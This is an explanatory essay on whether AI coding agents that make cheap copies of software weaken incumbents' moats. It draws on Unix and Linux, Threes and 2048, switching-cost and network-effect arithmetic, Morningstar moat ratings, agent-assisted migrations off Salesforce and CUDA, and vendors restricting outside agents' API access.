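In the 1990s, companies ran many of their most important programs on Unix. Hewlett-Packard (HP), IBM and Sun each sold their own version, usually with their expensive servers. Linux did much the same job for free.

Linux replaced Unix slowly at first. In 2004, when Linux was 13 years old, customers spent just over $2 billion on Unix software and $198 million on Linux, according to Network Computing's *What's Left Of Unix?* (2006). The Linux figure understates its use, since many users didn't pay for it. In mid-2006, Unix servers still made up 35% of the server market by revenue (ServerWatch's *The State of Enterprise Unix*).

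Unix server sales then collapsed. The table shows the research firm IDC's estimates of Unix server revenue, including the hardware. The last figure comes from Kerner (2013), *Linux Server Revenues Rise as UNIX Falls in 3Q13*.

| Quarter | Unix server revenue |
| --- | --- |
| Third quarter of 2005 | $3.9 billion |
| Second quarter of 2006 | $4.3 billion |
| Third quarter of 2013 | $1.3 billion |

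In the last of those quarters, Linux servers brought in $3.4 billion and Windows servers $6.1 billion. HP's version of Unix lasted until 31 December 2025, when support for its final release ended (OSnews' *HP-UX hits end of life today, and I'm sad* (2025)).

Free code was only part of the reason Unix lost business, since Windows took business from it too and wasn't free. Both Linux and Windows ran on x86 chips, the kind used in ordinary PCs, so a customer who switched could save on the machines as well as the software. In 2003 the online retailer Overstock replaced an eight-processor HP server with four Dell servers running Linux.

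Customers who switched to Linux could also keep many of their programs. By 2006, developers wrote most commercial applications either for Windows or in Java, which runs well on Linux. Oracle's database also ran on Linux. Unix had split into more than 200 versions, so even moving a program from one version to another often required changes.

Customers stayed with Unix where their programs didn't carry over to Linux. Ohio Savings Bank moved its mortgage-processing system from five large HP servers to a group of cheap Linux machines, and expected to save another $80,000 to $100,000 a year by ending some of its remaining HP maintenance contracts. But it kept HP's Unix for any application that wasn't available on Linux. North Dakota planned to move its Oracle database from Sun's Unix to Linux, but stopped when Oracle's chief executive said Sun's Unix was Oracle's preferred platform.

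Linux began as code that a student put on the internet, but it also had powerful supporters by the time it defeated Unix. IBM and HP promoted it even though they sold Unix, because they could earn money from Linux servers and from helping customers set them up.

Sun responded to Linux by matching its price. In 2005 it released its own Unix, Solaris, as free open-source software and charged no more for maintenance than Red Hat, the leading Linux seller. This persuaded millions of people to download Solaris, but it didn't keep Sun independent, and Oracle bought the company in 2010.

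### Web servers and databases

Free software won sooner among web servers, the programs that send pages to people's browsers. Volunteers released Apache in 1995, and by the following year it was the most widely used web server. Web servers and browsers communicate through a public standard, so a site's owner can switch server programs without visitors noticing.

Databases have been harder to replace. PostgreSQL and MySQL have been available free since the 1990s, and many websites use them. But when Ohio Savings Bank and Overstock replaced Unix with Linux, both kept running Oracle's database. Replacing Oracle would have meant moving their data, which the switch to Linux didn't require, and probably rewriting programs that relied on Oracle's own features.

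The market split between companies starting something new, which could choose a free database, and those with years of records in Oracle, which had good reasons to keep paying. A free copy can therefore take much of a market's growth before it takes many existing customers. One analyst made a similar point about Unix to Network Computing in 2006, when the server market was growing again but Linux and Windows were getting all the growth.

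### Threes and 2048

Small games have much less to keep players from switching. In Threes, which Asher Vollmer and Greg Wohlwend released in early 2014, players slide numbered tiles around a grid and combine them. Vollmer wrote the first prototype in ten hours, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Fighting the monsters*. The pair then spent more than a year, with interruptions, working out how to make it interesting. They added walls, arrows and a monster, and eventually removed them all. Anyone who played the finished game could learn its rules in a few minutes, so a copier could skip nearly all of that work.

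The first close copy, 1024, came out 21 days after Threes. It inspired Gabriele Cirulli, a 19-year-old web developer who hadn't played Threes, to write 2048 over a weekend. He published the code for anyone to use, and hundreds of variations followed.

Threes still did well. It reached number one in the App Store in 60 countries and was the most successful game Wohlwend had worked on. Kotaku's *2048's Massive Popularity Triggers Cloning Controversy* reports more than 580,000 players on Apple's gaming network within about two months. At $2 each, that would be roughly $1.2 million in sales before Apple's commission.

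But 2048 was free and became far better known. Ian Bogost, a game scholar, compared choosing between the two games to choosing between a supermarket's own corn flakes and Kellogg's. Players could switch without moving any files or persuading friends to join them.

Most of the copiers earned very little. The maker of 1024 told Giant Bomb's *Meet the Clones* that the game had brought in about $1,000, and Cirulli accepted only donations. But the French publisher Ketchapp added advertisements to a phone version of Cirulli's open-source game and took it to the top of the App Store's free chart. People had downloaded Ketchapp's games more than 700 million times by 2016, when the games company Ubisoft bought the publisher.

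Vollmer later regretted charging for Threes, feeling that it had squandered the game's potential (interview with Bevier in *Game Designers In Detail*). But it isn't clear that a free version would have earned more. The designers had considered advertising, but few games attract enough players for ads to support their makers.

The copies may also have reduced the supply of new games. Wohlwend told Giant Bomb that the experience had made working on mobile games less appealing, and half-jokingly said he would aim for "uncloneable games". If other designers react the same way, players get cheap copies of existing games but fewer original ones.

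### Is AI different from earlier tools?

AI can't make a copy of Office cheaper for customers than LibreOffice, which is already free, so history is a good guide to the effect of price. Office supports Immerman and Rodriguez's argument that the value of software companies was never in their code, but Unix shows that an established product can lose most of its market once customers can replace it easily and save a lot of money.

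But AI could make copies available for many more products. Volunteers have mostly written programs they wanted to use themselves, such as operating systems, databases and image editors. Few people would volunteer to write free scheduling software for dentists. Chisnall argues that there have always been far more problems for software to solve than people who could write it, so skilled programmers had plenty to do besides copying existing products.

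Most business software has therefore never had to compete with a good free copy, so we can't tell from its makers' survival whether they could withstand one. Office and Oracle's database are also unusually well protected, and a simple app that stores little data may be more like Threes.

Looking only at the best-known survivors can understate the risk that older software businesses faced. Lotus 1-2-3, the leading PC spreadsheet in the 1980s, lost its position to Microsoft's Excel as offices moved to Windows. Excel could open Lotus files, and Microsoft also controlled Windows. Many customers were already replacing part of their technology, which made it easier to change the rest, as in the move from Unix servers to cheap PC hardware.

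AI could also help copiers keep up with new versions. Earlier copiers were often chasing a product that grew while they worked. If the original grows by a fraction g each year, and a copier takes T years to reproduce the version that was on sale at the start, then on the day it is finished:

share of the original that the copy covers = 1 / (1 + g)^T

| Time to make the copy | Original grows 10% a year | Original grows 50% a year |
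| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 years | 39% | 2% |
| 5 years | 62% | 13% |
| 1 year | 91% | 67% |
| 2 weeks | 99.6% | 98% |

An incumbent gains a lot by improving its product faster if a copier needs five years to copy it, but almost nothing if the copier needs two weeks, because the copier can start again with each new version. If agents can really copy whole products in weeks, incumbents will lose a protection that they have had since the 1990s.

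However, agents haven't yet been able to copy complex products in two weeks, the time in the last row of the table. PhotoCraft's developers had a first version of their Photoshop copy after about two weeks, but in November they still rated it less than half ready for professional work. Agents may be much closer to copying simpler apps in that time.

The calculation also gives every feature equal weight. Many customers use only a small part of a large product, and for them a copy of a five-year-old version may be good enough. LibreOffice has long offered this kind of alternative to Microsoft Office. Most organisations still pay Microsoft, but a firm that needs only letters and simple spreadsheets can already switch.

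Incumbents can use the new tools too. Microsoft had 30 million paid seats for its Copilot assistant by July 2026, twice as many as two quarters earlier, according to Office 365 for IT Pros. That is still only about 6.5% of its Microsoft 365 seats, after three years of heavy promotion. But Microsoft can sell AI to hundreds of millions of people who already use its software, while a newcomer has to find its customers first. About 50 million programmers use GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, so Microsoft also earns money from some people who may be building rival products.

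Having the same tools as its competitors won't protect every incumbent. A company that uses agents to cut its programming costs can afford to lower its prices, but it will still earn less if it has to lower them to compete with copies. Sun could match its rivals' free Linux by offering Solaris for free, but that meant giving up the money it had charged for Solaris.

In the past, making a serious copy usually took either a company with its own reasons to pay for it, as Sun had with StarOffice, or years of work by volunteers. Anyone can now use coding agents, sometimes for a few thousand dollars, so a popular app could attract hundreds of copies, as Threes did. Those copies would put pressure on the original's price, but most of the copiers would make little profit. Ketchapp did much better than the maker of 1024, even though it started from code that someone else had given away. Its advantage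 was probably its ability to get free games in front of players and sell advertisements, which cheaper programming doesn't give every copier.

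## What keeps customers from moving to a cheaper copy?

A customer who could buy a perfect copy for less than half the price may still have good reasons to stay with the original. Switching can cost more than it saves, and a copy of the code doesn't include some of what the customer pays for, such as contact with other users. Many customers stay for these reasons, but the seller often has to lower its price.

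In Acquired's interview *7 Powers with Hamilton Helmer* (2020), Helmer, the strategy consultant who wrote *7 Powers*, says that a lasting advantage requires both a benefit, which makes a company's business better than its rivals', and a barrier, which stops rivals from taking that benefit away. Good features can be a benefit, but if anyone can copy them, the barrier has to come from somewhere else.

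### Switching costs

Suppose a firm with 200 users pays $100 per user per month for an app. A copy costs $40, the least its seller can charge without losing money. Switching would cost the firm $300,000.

| Cost of moving | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Training 200 people for 10 hours each, at $50 an hour | $100,000 |
| Transferring and checking old records | $80,000 |
| Reconnecting eight other programs, at $10,000 each | $80,000 |
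| Keeping the old app for two months as a backup | $40,000 |

These amounts are invented, but Morningstar's *Software Industry Outlook* (2026) lists similar costs: retraining staff, redesigning business processes and rebuilding connections between programs. It adds that switching may put customers' data at risk.

Over three years, the firm would pay $720,000 for the original or $288,000 for the copy. Moving saves $432,000, which is $132,000 more than it costs, so the firm leaves. But the incumbent can keep the firm by cutting its price. At a new price P, the firm stays as long as moving would save less than it costs:

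(P − 40) × 200 users × 36 months < 300,000

This holds for any price below $81.67. At $81, for example, moving would save only $295,200.

The copy has now cut the incumbent's revenue from this firm by 19% without winning a customer, so counting the customers who leave would miss the loss. If the incumbent spends $60 a month on each user, its monthly profit per user drops from $40 to $21, or by almost half.

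*Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) derives the same rule from a model in which a customer buys twice and sellers can't commit to future prices. On the second purchase, the original seller charges just under its rival's cost plus the customer's switching cost. In the example, that is $40 plus a switching cost of $41.67 (the $300,000 spread over 200 users and 36 months). If another copier could sell for $30, the incumbent would have to cut its price by a further $10, even with the switching cost unchanged.

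The price the incumbent can charge also depends on how far ahead the firm plans. If the firm expects to use the app for five years, the incumbent can charge only $65. If the firm looks just one year ahead, moving would save $144,000 and cost $300,000, so it would stay with the incumbent at $100, or even at $160.

A copier could offer to pay for the move. Faster Than Normal, a website that summarises Helmer's book, describes the barrier as the cost of compensating customers who switch. Here the copier would have to spend $300,000 to win a firm that pays it $288,000 over three years. At $40 the copier only breaks even, so it could never recover the $300,000, however long the firm stayed. The offer makes sense only if the copier can raise the price later.

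Helmer adds that switching costs earn a seller money only if customers keep buying, so they are worth more to SaaS companies, whose customers pay every month, than to companies whose customers buy software once. Rivals try to make switching easier by building tools that convert customers' files, but Helmer says these conversions have never worked very well for chip-design software, where engineers rely on libraries of parts made for one company's tools.

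Switching is hard partly because users have to learn new habits. According to *10 Years Building Vertical Software* (2026), users of the Bloomberg Terminal, a financial data service, spend years memorising its commands, which is one reason Bloomberg can charge $25,000 per person a year. Switching gets easier as more people learn the copy, since a new employee may already know it from a previous job.

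### Why copies win new customers first

As with free databases, a copy appeals most to companies that have never used the original. Penn (2026) points out in *Software Is No Longer a Moat* that a company without legacy data isn't locked in, so it can compare the original at $100 with the copy at $40.

The incumbent could offer new customers a lower price, but its existing customers might demand the same. Suppose it has ten customers of the size described above. Moving would cost one of them $300,000 and the other nine $600,000 each. Each of the nine would save only $432,000 by leaving, so they stay at $100. A private discount to keep the tenth customer would cost the incumbent about $137,000 over three years. If it had to give all ten the same price, keeping that customer would cost $1.37 million. Losing the customer would cost at most $720,000, so the incumbent is better off letting it go.

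Sellers with many locked-in customers keep their prices high, which leaves room for an entrant that wants only new customers. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, calls this the "fat-cat" effect. Switching costs can therefore make it easier to start a small rival, although they also make it harder for that rival to take over the market.

A newcomer benefits from counter-positioning when the incumbent would hurt its own existing sales by matching the newcomer's business model. Helmer warns that this protects the newcomer only from the incumbent. Other newcomers can adopt the same model, so a copier that charges $40 could be undercut by another that charges $30.

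### How strong are switching costs in practice?

Economists have modelled switching costs much more often than they have measured them. Farrell and Klemperer cite Greenstein's study of US federal agencies' mainframe purchases in the 1970s. Agencies tended to buy again from their existing supplier, even after Greenstein accounted for other reasons that supplier might have suited them.

Cloud computing, in which companies rent servers and storage, is a more recent example. Fewer than 1% of UK customers switch providers each year, according to TechRadar's *UK looks to stop "harmful" cloud domination by AWS, Microsoft*. Satisfied customers also stay, so this figure alone doesn't prove that customers are trapped. But the *Cloud Services Market Investigation* (2025) by the CMA, the UK's competition regulator, found that competition was not working well. It blamed fees for taking data out, incompatible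 interfaces and a shortage of staff with the right skills, among other things. Amazon and Microsoft have since agreed to change their fees and make it easier to use several providers, according to Steptoe's *UK Competition and Markets Authority Accepts Voluntary Commitments*.

Moving a company's servers is usually a bigger job than replacing one of its apps, so the figure for most software is probably higher than 1%.

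### Network effects

Some products are worth more when more people use them. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, split what a customer is willing to pay into two parts:

willingness to pay = r + v(y)

Here r is the product's value to a customer if nobody else uses it, y is the number of users the customer expects it to have, and v(y) is the value those users add. Each extra user always adds value, but less than the one before.

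Suppose people use an app to message other companies. The app also organises their notes, which is worth $30 a month to each user even if nobody else uses it. The contacts they can reach through it add $50. The app costs $40 a month. A copy is free but has few users, so the contacts they can reach through it add only $5.

| Choice | Basic value | Value of contacts | Price | Net benefit per month |
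| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stay with the original | $30 | $50 | $40 | $40 |
| Move to the copy alone | $30 | $5 | $0 | $35 |
| Move along with everyone else | $30 | $50 | $0 | $80 |

Each customer would be $40 a month better off if they all moved together, but anyone who moves alone loses $5. Customers therefore do what they expect the others to do. Katz and Shapiro show that a market can settle on everyone staying or everyone leaving, because these expectations are self-fulfilling.

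The incumbent can charge up to $45 before any customer gains by moving alone to the free copy. Unlike a switching cost, which a customer bears once, the drawback of being without contacts recurs every month, so a longer planning horizon doesn't help the copier.

The incumbent would lose this advantage if users of the copy could exchange messages with users of the original. Both products would then offer the full $50 worth of contacts, and the incumbent could charge no more than the copy. Katz and Shapiro find that companies with large networks tend to oppose compatibility, while those with small networks tend to want it. Email providers are compatible in this way, so people can switch and still write to everyone they know.

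Klemperer thinks entering a market against an incompatible network is "often nearly impossible". Some economists, notably Liebowitz and Margolis, doubt that network effects matter so much in general, though Klemperer considers this a minority view.

A large number of users isn't always enough, though. Helmer uses the taxi app Uber as an example. More drivers mean shorter waits, but once a city has plenty, adding more makes little difference. A rival such as Lyft can reach that point too, so Helmer doubts that the network gives Uber much lasting profit.

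How well a network effect protects an app also depends on who the other users are. Gil distinguishes local network effects, such as those among colleagues who use Slack, from global ones, such as those on Instagram. A company can overcome a local effect by telling all its staff to move on the same day, which leaves only the usual work and expense of switching. It can't order its clients and suppliers to move, so channels between companies should protect Slack better than channels within a single company.

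Gil thinks few SaaS companies have true network effects. Immerman and Rodriguez see them in more companies, including Salesforce, whose software tracks a company's customers and sales. They argue that Salesforce is more useful to each new buyer because many people already know how to run it and many other companies make add-ons for it. Gil agrees that the add-ons make Salesforce hard to leave but calls this a platform effect, so the disagreement is partly about terminology. Either way, a copy of only Salesforce's own features would lack the add-ons.

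### Scale, brand and exclusive data

A large seller can spread its fixed costs over more customers. Suppose it costs $6 million a year to follow the payment rules of every country a service covers. That comes to $60 per customer for a seller with 100,000 customers and $6,000 per customer for a copier with 1,000, so the copier can't match the price. Immerman and Rodriguez point to Stripe, which processes online payments and handles such rules for its clients in dozens of countries. But they don't consider scale a defining protection for most software. Writing code is also a fixed cost, so when it gets cheaper, a large seller gains less by spreading it.

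Brand, in Helmer's sense, makes people value a product more than an identical one because of what they know about the seller's past (Goodbooks' *7 Powers*). This preference can be rational. Suppose the 200-user app runs a large company's payroll, and a serious failure would cost $2 million. The company puts the chance of a failure at 1% a year with the incumbent and 10% with an unknown seller. Moving would raise its expected loss from $20,000 to $200,000 a year. The extra $180,000 exceeds the $144,000 a year it would save in fees, so it would stay even if moving cost nothing.

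The copy may be as reliable as the original, but its seller needs years of good service to prove it. The person choosing the software also has a job to protect, so a known brand is the safer choice. Immerman and Rodriguez quote the old saying that "no one got fired for buying IBM". Brand matters less for a photo filter, because a bad result wastes only a few seconds of the user's time.

Exclusive data is an example of what Helmer calls a cornered resource. The legal publishers Thomson Reuters, LexisNexis and Wolters Kluwer built their research tools on broad proprietary access to case law and regulatory material, according to *Defensible Moats for Vertical AI Application Companies in a New Competitive Landscape* (2026). A competitor could copy the features of such a tool but would still lack the material that customers use it to search.

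Sellers may exaggerate how well their data protects them. Gil thinks the advantages of data are overstated, except in very large consumer products and some specialised industries. Immerman and Rodriguez expect collecting public data in a convenient form to become less valuable, because anyone will be able to do it. Data that belongs to the customer, such as a company's accounts, only adds to switching costs, because a customer that can export its data can take it elsewhere.

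### Distribution, integrations and approvals

An app can also keep its customers because of how they buy it. Gil attributes the rapid growth of Teams to Microsoft selling it in a bundle to its existing business customers. If a chat tool comes with an office package and the package costs the same without it, a company saves nothing by dropping the tool, so even a copy that costs $5 a month would add to its expenses.

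Bundles also save customers from assessing a new supplier. Gil notes that large companies often buy a worse product from an existing supplier because a better one from a new supplier would have to pass months of reviews. A company selling a copy has to pay its own sales staff during those months. Even if the copy is perfect, the company loses money if winning a customer costs more than that customer will ever bring in.

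Long contracts also slow copiers down. Gil says customers in some industries sign up for five to seven years. If all of them sign for five, only about a fifth can leave in any one year. In the EU, customers of many online services can now leave partway through a contract on two months' notice or less (Mishcon de Reya, *EU Data Act*, 2025). From 12 January 2027, SaaS sellers can't charge them for switching, but penalties for ending a contract early remain possible (DLA Piper, 2025). The law also doesn't cover the cost of retraining the customer's staff.

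Integrations, or connections to other software, make switching harder, especially for programs at the centre of a company. Gil's examples include SAP and NetSuite, which companies use to run their finances and operations. Connecting one to a customer's other systems takes several quarters, and the work differs for each customer. A competitor copying SAP can reproduce its standard features once, but must redo the connections for every company that switches.

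Regulatory approval protects a seller because it applies to a particular company or product, so a copy that behaves the same way doesn't inherit it. A program that handles investments may need a company with a broker's licence behind it, and a company that copies the program would need its own. Malo and colleagues cite Klotz's argument that regulated and mission-critical systems will remain harder to replace than simple utilities. They note that the argument is conditional and isn't based on records of which customers have left.

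Approval doesn't always protect a seller from rivals, and it can't stop demand from falling. Fair Isaac produces the FICO score, which US lenders use to judge borrowers. Octus, a credit research firm, considers Fair Isaac's protection mainly institutional and regulatory, and rates its AI risk low. Fair Isaac faces a more immediate threat from VantageScore, a competing score, in part of the mortgage market. Octus also rates the AI risk low for Consensus Cloud, which sells online fax services to customers with strict compliance rules, but those customers are sending fewer faxes.

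Approval may not protect the seller's prices either. Morningstar's *Lower moat ratings on four ASX shares due to AI* describes Fineos, which sells software to insurers, as better defended than ordinary software companies because of its licences, data and cautious customers. The analysts still think Fineos may have to keep cutting prices and investing more, because AI could make its features much cheaper to reproduce. As with the 200-user firm, customers might stay while the seller's profit shrinks.

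### Which software has strong protection?

One way to judge an app is to ask what a customer would still lack with a perfect copy of its code.

| Kind of software | What the copy would lack | Protection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payment network, marketplace or social network | The other users | Strong |
| Legal or financial research service | Licensed or private data | Strong if the data is exclusive |
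| Regulated medical or financial system | Approvals and a safety record | Strong while the rules last |
| Accounting or payroll system in a large company | Old records, connections and trained staff | Strong for existing customers, weaker for new ones |
| Chat or project tool used within one company | Message history and habits | Moderate |
| File converter, simple game or personal to-do list | Almost nothing | Weak |

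Many products belong in more than one row. The investor Tunguz (2026) names Veeva, AppFolio and Procore, which serve drug companies, property managers and builders respectively. Tunguz credits such companies with regulatory barriers, deep integrations and years of industry data. A rival would have to overcome all of these at once.

The research firm Morningstar made a similar assessment in March 2026, when it reviewed 132 companies that AI might disrupt. Morningstar calls a moat wide if it expects unusually high returns to last at least 20 years, and narrow if it expects a company to stay competitive for at least 10. According to *AI isn’t an economic moat killer, but it will disrupt industries*, Morningstar lowered 40 moat ratings and raised two. Companies with network effects were downgraded at the lowest rate. Close to half of the downgraded companies had moats based on switching costs,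 though this is partly because such moats are so common in software.

The downgrades were concentrated in payroll services, IT services and software for large organisations. The downgraded companies included Workday, Adobe and Salesforce, according to Morningstar's *AI and Economic Moats*. The analysts were more confident about stock exchanges, cybersecurity firms and Synopsys, which makes chip-design software.

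These ratings are forecasts, not reports that customers have left. Half of the 40 downgrades were from wide to narrow, so Morningstar still expects those 20 companies to stay competitive for at least a decade. The payroll downgrades also show that a system full of important records isn't automatically safe. AI may lower the cost of moving those records, and a customer with fewer employees pays for fewer users.

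Immerman and Rodriguez are optimistic about software as a whole but expect some companies to struggle. They are most worried about apps that do little more than display data conveniently, and about old systems of record with outdated interfaces and prices that rise every year. The old systems have high switching costs, but their owners have given customers a strong reason to leave.

### Was code ever a moat?

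Gil calls most new SaaS products easy to clone because they take little work to build. A start-up with two to five people typically launches its product within 6 to 12 months, and a similar team could copy it about as quickly. Many such products still grew into huge companies once they had other protections. The marketing writer Seth Godin makes a similar point about networks in *Disposable software*. He believes that new software is now often easier to write than old software is to maintain, but that a new program does little to help a competitor against an organisation at the centre of a network.

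In *Simply Having a Large Codebase is No Longer a Moat*, Lessin thinks code did protect many established companies. Their programs had grown so large, with so many special cases, patches and old decisions, that newcomers couldn't afford to reproduce them. He argues that AI is removing this barrier because it can produce large amounts of routine code quickly. He suggests building simpler versions of bloated products, or betting against the shares of companies that have no other protection.

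Gil and Lessin mostly describe products of different ages. A team of five can copy what a similar team built last year, but not a product that 500 people have been building since 2005. Gil, too, counts a very broad product as a moat.

Gil also explains why few people copied young start-ups even when it was easy. Outsiders can't always tell which start-ups are succeeding, founders prefer their own ideas, and good engineers don't want to work on a clone. So a lack of copies in the past doesn't prove that the code was hard to write. Coding agents remove at least the hiring problem, since they can do the work those engineers don't want.

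In *Three Moats That AI Can't Commoditize*, the blogger stroupaloop (2026) goes further than Lessin and argues that switching costs and data lock-in were only ever the expense of rebuilding software. This is too strong, because the 200-user firm in the example still faced a bill of $300,000 even though someone had already built the copy. The $80,000 for reconnecting other programs is mostly programming, as is some of the work on old records, but the $100,000 for training is not.

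Writers who agree that code was one moat among several still disagree about how often it was the main one. OnlyCFO, a newsletter about software finance, says that many companies relied on it. A reader asked for an example and argued that investors would already have valued such a company lower, doubting that its profits could last. Morningstar's *Gen AI Disruption Is Real* says that AI lowers the profit companies can earn from coding, so the damage to each company depends on how much of its value came from coding.

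But cheap code can hurt even a company that relied mainly on switching costs to keep its customers. Switching costs let a seller charge a certain amount more than the next-best alternative, and the price of that alternative depends partly on what it cost to write. Suppose the 200-user firm's cheapest alternative cost $90 before the copy appeared. The firm would have stayed with the incumbent at any price up to about $131, so the incumbent could safely charge $100. The $40 copy lowers that limit to just under $82, even though moving costs the same as before, so the incumbent can no longer charge $100 without giving the firm a reason to leave.

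## Does AI weaken those other protections too?

Immerman and Rodriguez argue that the value of software companies was never in their code. Even if they are right, AI is already weakening some of these companies' other protections. Agents can move a small company's records to a new app and rebuild its connections to other software in a few weeks, and people who work through an AI assistant have less reason to care which app it uses. Network effects hold up better, and software companies have begun to restrict outside agents' access to the data in their apps.

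### How cheaper moves lower the price

The 200-user firm in the earlier example could replace its $100 app with a $40 copy. Suppose agents cut the firm's switching cost from $300,000 to $100,000, split as follows (these amounts are also invented).

| | Before | With agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training 200 people | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| Transferring and checking old records | $80,000 | $15,000 |
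| Reconnecting eight other programs | $80,000 | $15,000 |
| Keeping the old app as a backup | $40,000 | $20,000 |
| Total cost of moving | $300,000 | $100,000 |
| Highest price the incumbent can charge | about $82 | about $54 |

The last row uses the same three-year calculation as before. If the incumbent spends $60 a month on each user, charging $54 would lose it $6 per user each month, so it would do better to let the firm leave. It can keep the firm at a profit only as long as moving would cost the firm more than $144,000.

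Agents that handle only the records and connections would cut the total less, to $170,000, and the incumbent could still charge $63. The rest of the saving depends on how much training people need and how long the firm keeps the old app running.

Customers who don't plan far ahead also become harder to keep. A firm that looked only one year ahead would once have stayed at any price up to $165. If moving costs $100,000, it would leave at any price above $82.

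### How quickly can agents move a company?

Replicated, a software company, replaced Salesforce with a rival, Attio, in five weeks in spring 2026. Renewing Salesforce would have cost $21,000 a year for a sales team of four, according to *attio-migration*, an account by someone who worked on the move. AI agents transferred more than 15,000 do-not-contact records, reassigned accounts and reconciled deal data. The team also replaced the connections to its other tools. It hired no consultant, lost no data and now saves about $13,000 a year on licences.

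If the move took one person's full time at $4,000 a week, it cost $20,000 and will take about 18 months to pay for itself. But Replicated's Salesforce system needed a clean-up of roughly the same size anyway, so moving may have added little work.

Replicated had only four salespeople to retrain, and it already had a full copy of its Salesforce data in Snowflake, a separate data store, because a service called Fivetran had been copying it there.

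Salesforce Ben, a news site about Salesforce's products, quotes a co-founder of Oplign, which left HubSpot, a Salesforce rival, over a weekend with Claude's help. The open-source replacement has about 90% of the features and costs less than 5% as much per month. Both accounts come from people describing their own success at small companies. They make it believable that a small sales team can leave its software vendor cheaply, but they are weak evidence that a bank could.

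### Rules that agents leave behind

Older and larger systems contain many rules that nobody has written down elsewhere. In *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (Alves, Politowski and Montandon, 2026), Claude Code rewrote 12 features of a shopping mall management program that was more than 20 years old and written in a language Microsoft has discontinued. The agent had the old source code, and it kept the old database, so it didn't have to move any data. The rewrite took 59 minutes and cost $50.29.

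The researchers then checked 331 business rules and database operations and found 70% worked as before. The share was 92% for the simplest features and 47% for the most complex.

Of the 100 failures, 94 were things the agent had left out and 6 were things it had built wrongly. In the original program, for example, some purchase requests stayed pending until the right managers received an email and approved them. The new version sent no email and created the requests without approval.

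A customer moving to a copy has to carry over its own approval steps, reports and exceptions, though it doesn't have to rewrite the app. A missing approval step produces no error message, so the customer might discover it only after someone has bought something they shouldn't have. The agent had one attempt and used a model from early 2026, so a newer model with a person checking its work should do better.

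### Nvidia, AMD and CUDA

AI companies that want to buy fewer chips from Nvidia also face switching costs. They program those chips with Nvidia's CUDA software, and adapting the code to another company's chips takes specialist work.

One such move is Anthropic's three-day switch to AMD's chips. Downing's *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview wrote nearly all the kernels, the routines that carry out calculations on a chip. Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, told investors in November 2026 that it needed "basically no human intervention", according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Says Its AI Model Cut AMD Chip Switch to Three Days* (2026).

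The three days of work covered only part of a full move to AMD's chips. Anthropic got prompt processing, the stage in which a model reads its input, working at a useful speed for one model on one type of AMD chip. Training new models on AMD's chips would be a separate job. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had a reason to make its technology sound impressive.

The claim is still plausible, because there was a working version to compare against and speed is easy to measure. In an earlier case, Claude Code converted some CUDA code to run on AMD's chips in half an hour. Zuhair, in *The “Famous” Claude Code Has Managed to Port NVIDIA’s CUDA Backend*, thought the method might work for simpler kernels but not complex ones. If Anthropic's account is right, agents can now handle nearly all the kernels a leading model needs for this stage.

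Faster conversion could matter most to smaller buyers. Suppose the work used to take ten engineers a year, at $400,000 each. A company spending $5 million on chips wouldn't have paid $4 million for that, while one spending $5 billion could easily afford it but might not want to wait a year. If agents can do the job in days, both can bargain with Nvidia, even if neither leaves.

Nvidia has protections besides CUDA, though. In *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?*, an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Shan, Nishball and Xie (2026) say they once gave AMD no chance of catching up in AI chips, but now give it a great chance if it can solve two problems. AMD's new racks of chips are slow to produce, and its programmers don't have enough chips for testing. Coding agents have worsened the shortage, because each agent needs chips to test its code on.

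AMD announced in July that Anthropic would deploy up to two gigawatts of AMD's next-generation chips. According to Shan and colleagues, those chips need different kernels from the ones Anthropic was using, so Anthropic will have to redo some of its work. They also expect Nvidia's revenue to keep growing strongly because the whole market is growing. CUDA could therefore become a weaker moat while Nvidia's sales are still rising.

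### When an agent uses the software

Familiar screens matter less when an agent uses the app on someone's behalf. The agent can bypass the screens and work through the app's API, which lets other programs read and change the app's data. If the 200-user firm's staff gave most of their instructions to an assistant, they would have much less to relearn after switching apps, which is how the training bill in the table could fall by half.

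Agents can also influence which product a company buys. Replicated had three requirements for a new product, and Attio best met all of them. One was that Shelley, an AI agent on Replicated's sales team, could use the product's API directly from the first day.

Lloyd describes a similar change at Warp, which built its own interface on top of a hiring platform's API. Warp's staff barely use the platform's screens any more. Lloyd calls the platform a "glorified database" and doesn't expect to renew the subscription. Warp would still need somewhere to keep its records, but its staff might not notice if the records moved.

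### Assistants placed over many apps

A general assistant can come between a seller and its customers. Someone might ask Claude to remove the background from a photo and let it choose the program. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the same risk for platforms that decide what their users see. Once people have agents that gather information from several sources and rank it for them, the platform becomes a "commodity pipe".

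Adobe is building an assistant that works inside other companies' chatbots, starting with Claude, according to Axios' *Adobe brings agentic AI to Firefly, with Claude next*. David Wadhwani, who runs Adobe's creativity and productivity business, thinks this could attract new customers. He may be right, since many people who would never open Photoshop will ask a chatbot to fix a photo. But they might not notice if the chatbot later switched to a cheaper editor, so a copy such as PhotoCraft could win many users by persuading one chatbot company to use it.

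Neely counts customer relationships among the advantages that AI leaves intact. This claim is less convincing for a seller whose customers mostly deal with an AI assistant.

The company that makes the AI coding assistant may gain more from this than anyone who uses it to copy an app. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) warns of "software production lock-in", in which an organisation comes to depend on particular AI models and tools to produce its software. For example, a company that used Claude to move off Salesforce could then find it hard to leave Anthropic.

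### Restricting agents or charging them

Sellers can resist by controlling access to the data. In April 2026, SAP barred outside AI agents from its APIs unless they use a method it has approved. The ban covers systems that "plan, select, or execute sequences of API calls", according to PYMNTS's *ServiceNow, SAP and Workday Make AI Agents Pay to Play*. SAP permits its own agents, but not the connectors its partners built for Microsoft's and Salesforce's assistants. UC Today's *Enterprise Software Giants Are Changing the Rules on AI Agent Access* concludes that many existing connections now break SAP's terms. After a user group objected, SAP's chief executive told investors that customers wouldn't have to pay to reach their own data.

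In April, Salesforce launched Headless 360, which lets agents use its data without going through its screens, and its executives have presented this as a new source of revenue, according to CIO (2026). Salesforce also requires outside agents to identify themselves and forbids them to conceal their identity by working through other agents. It gives security as a reason, which is fair when agents handle customer lists, but the rule also makes agents easier to count and bill.

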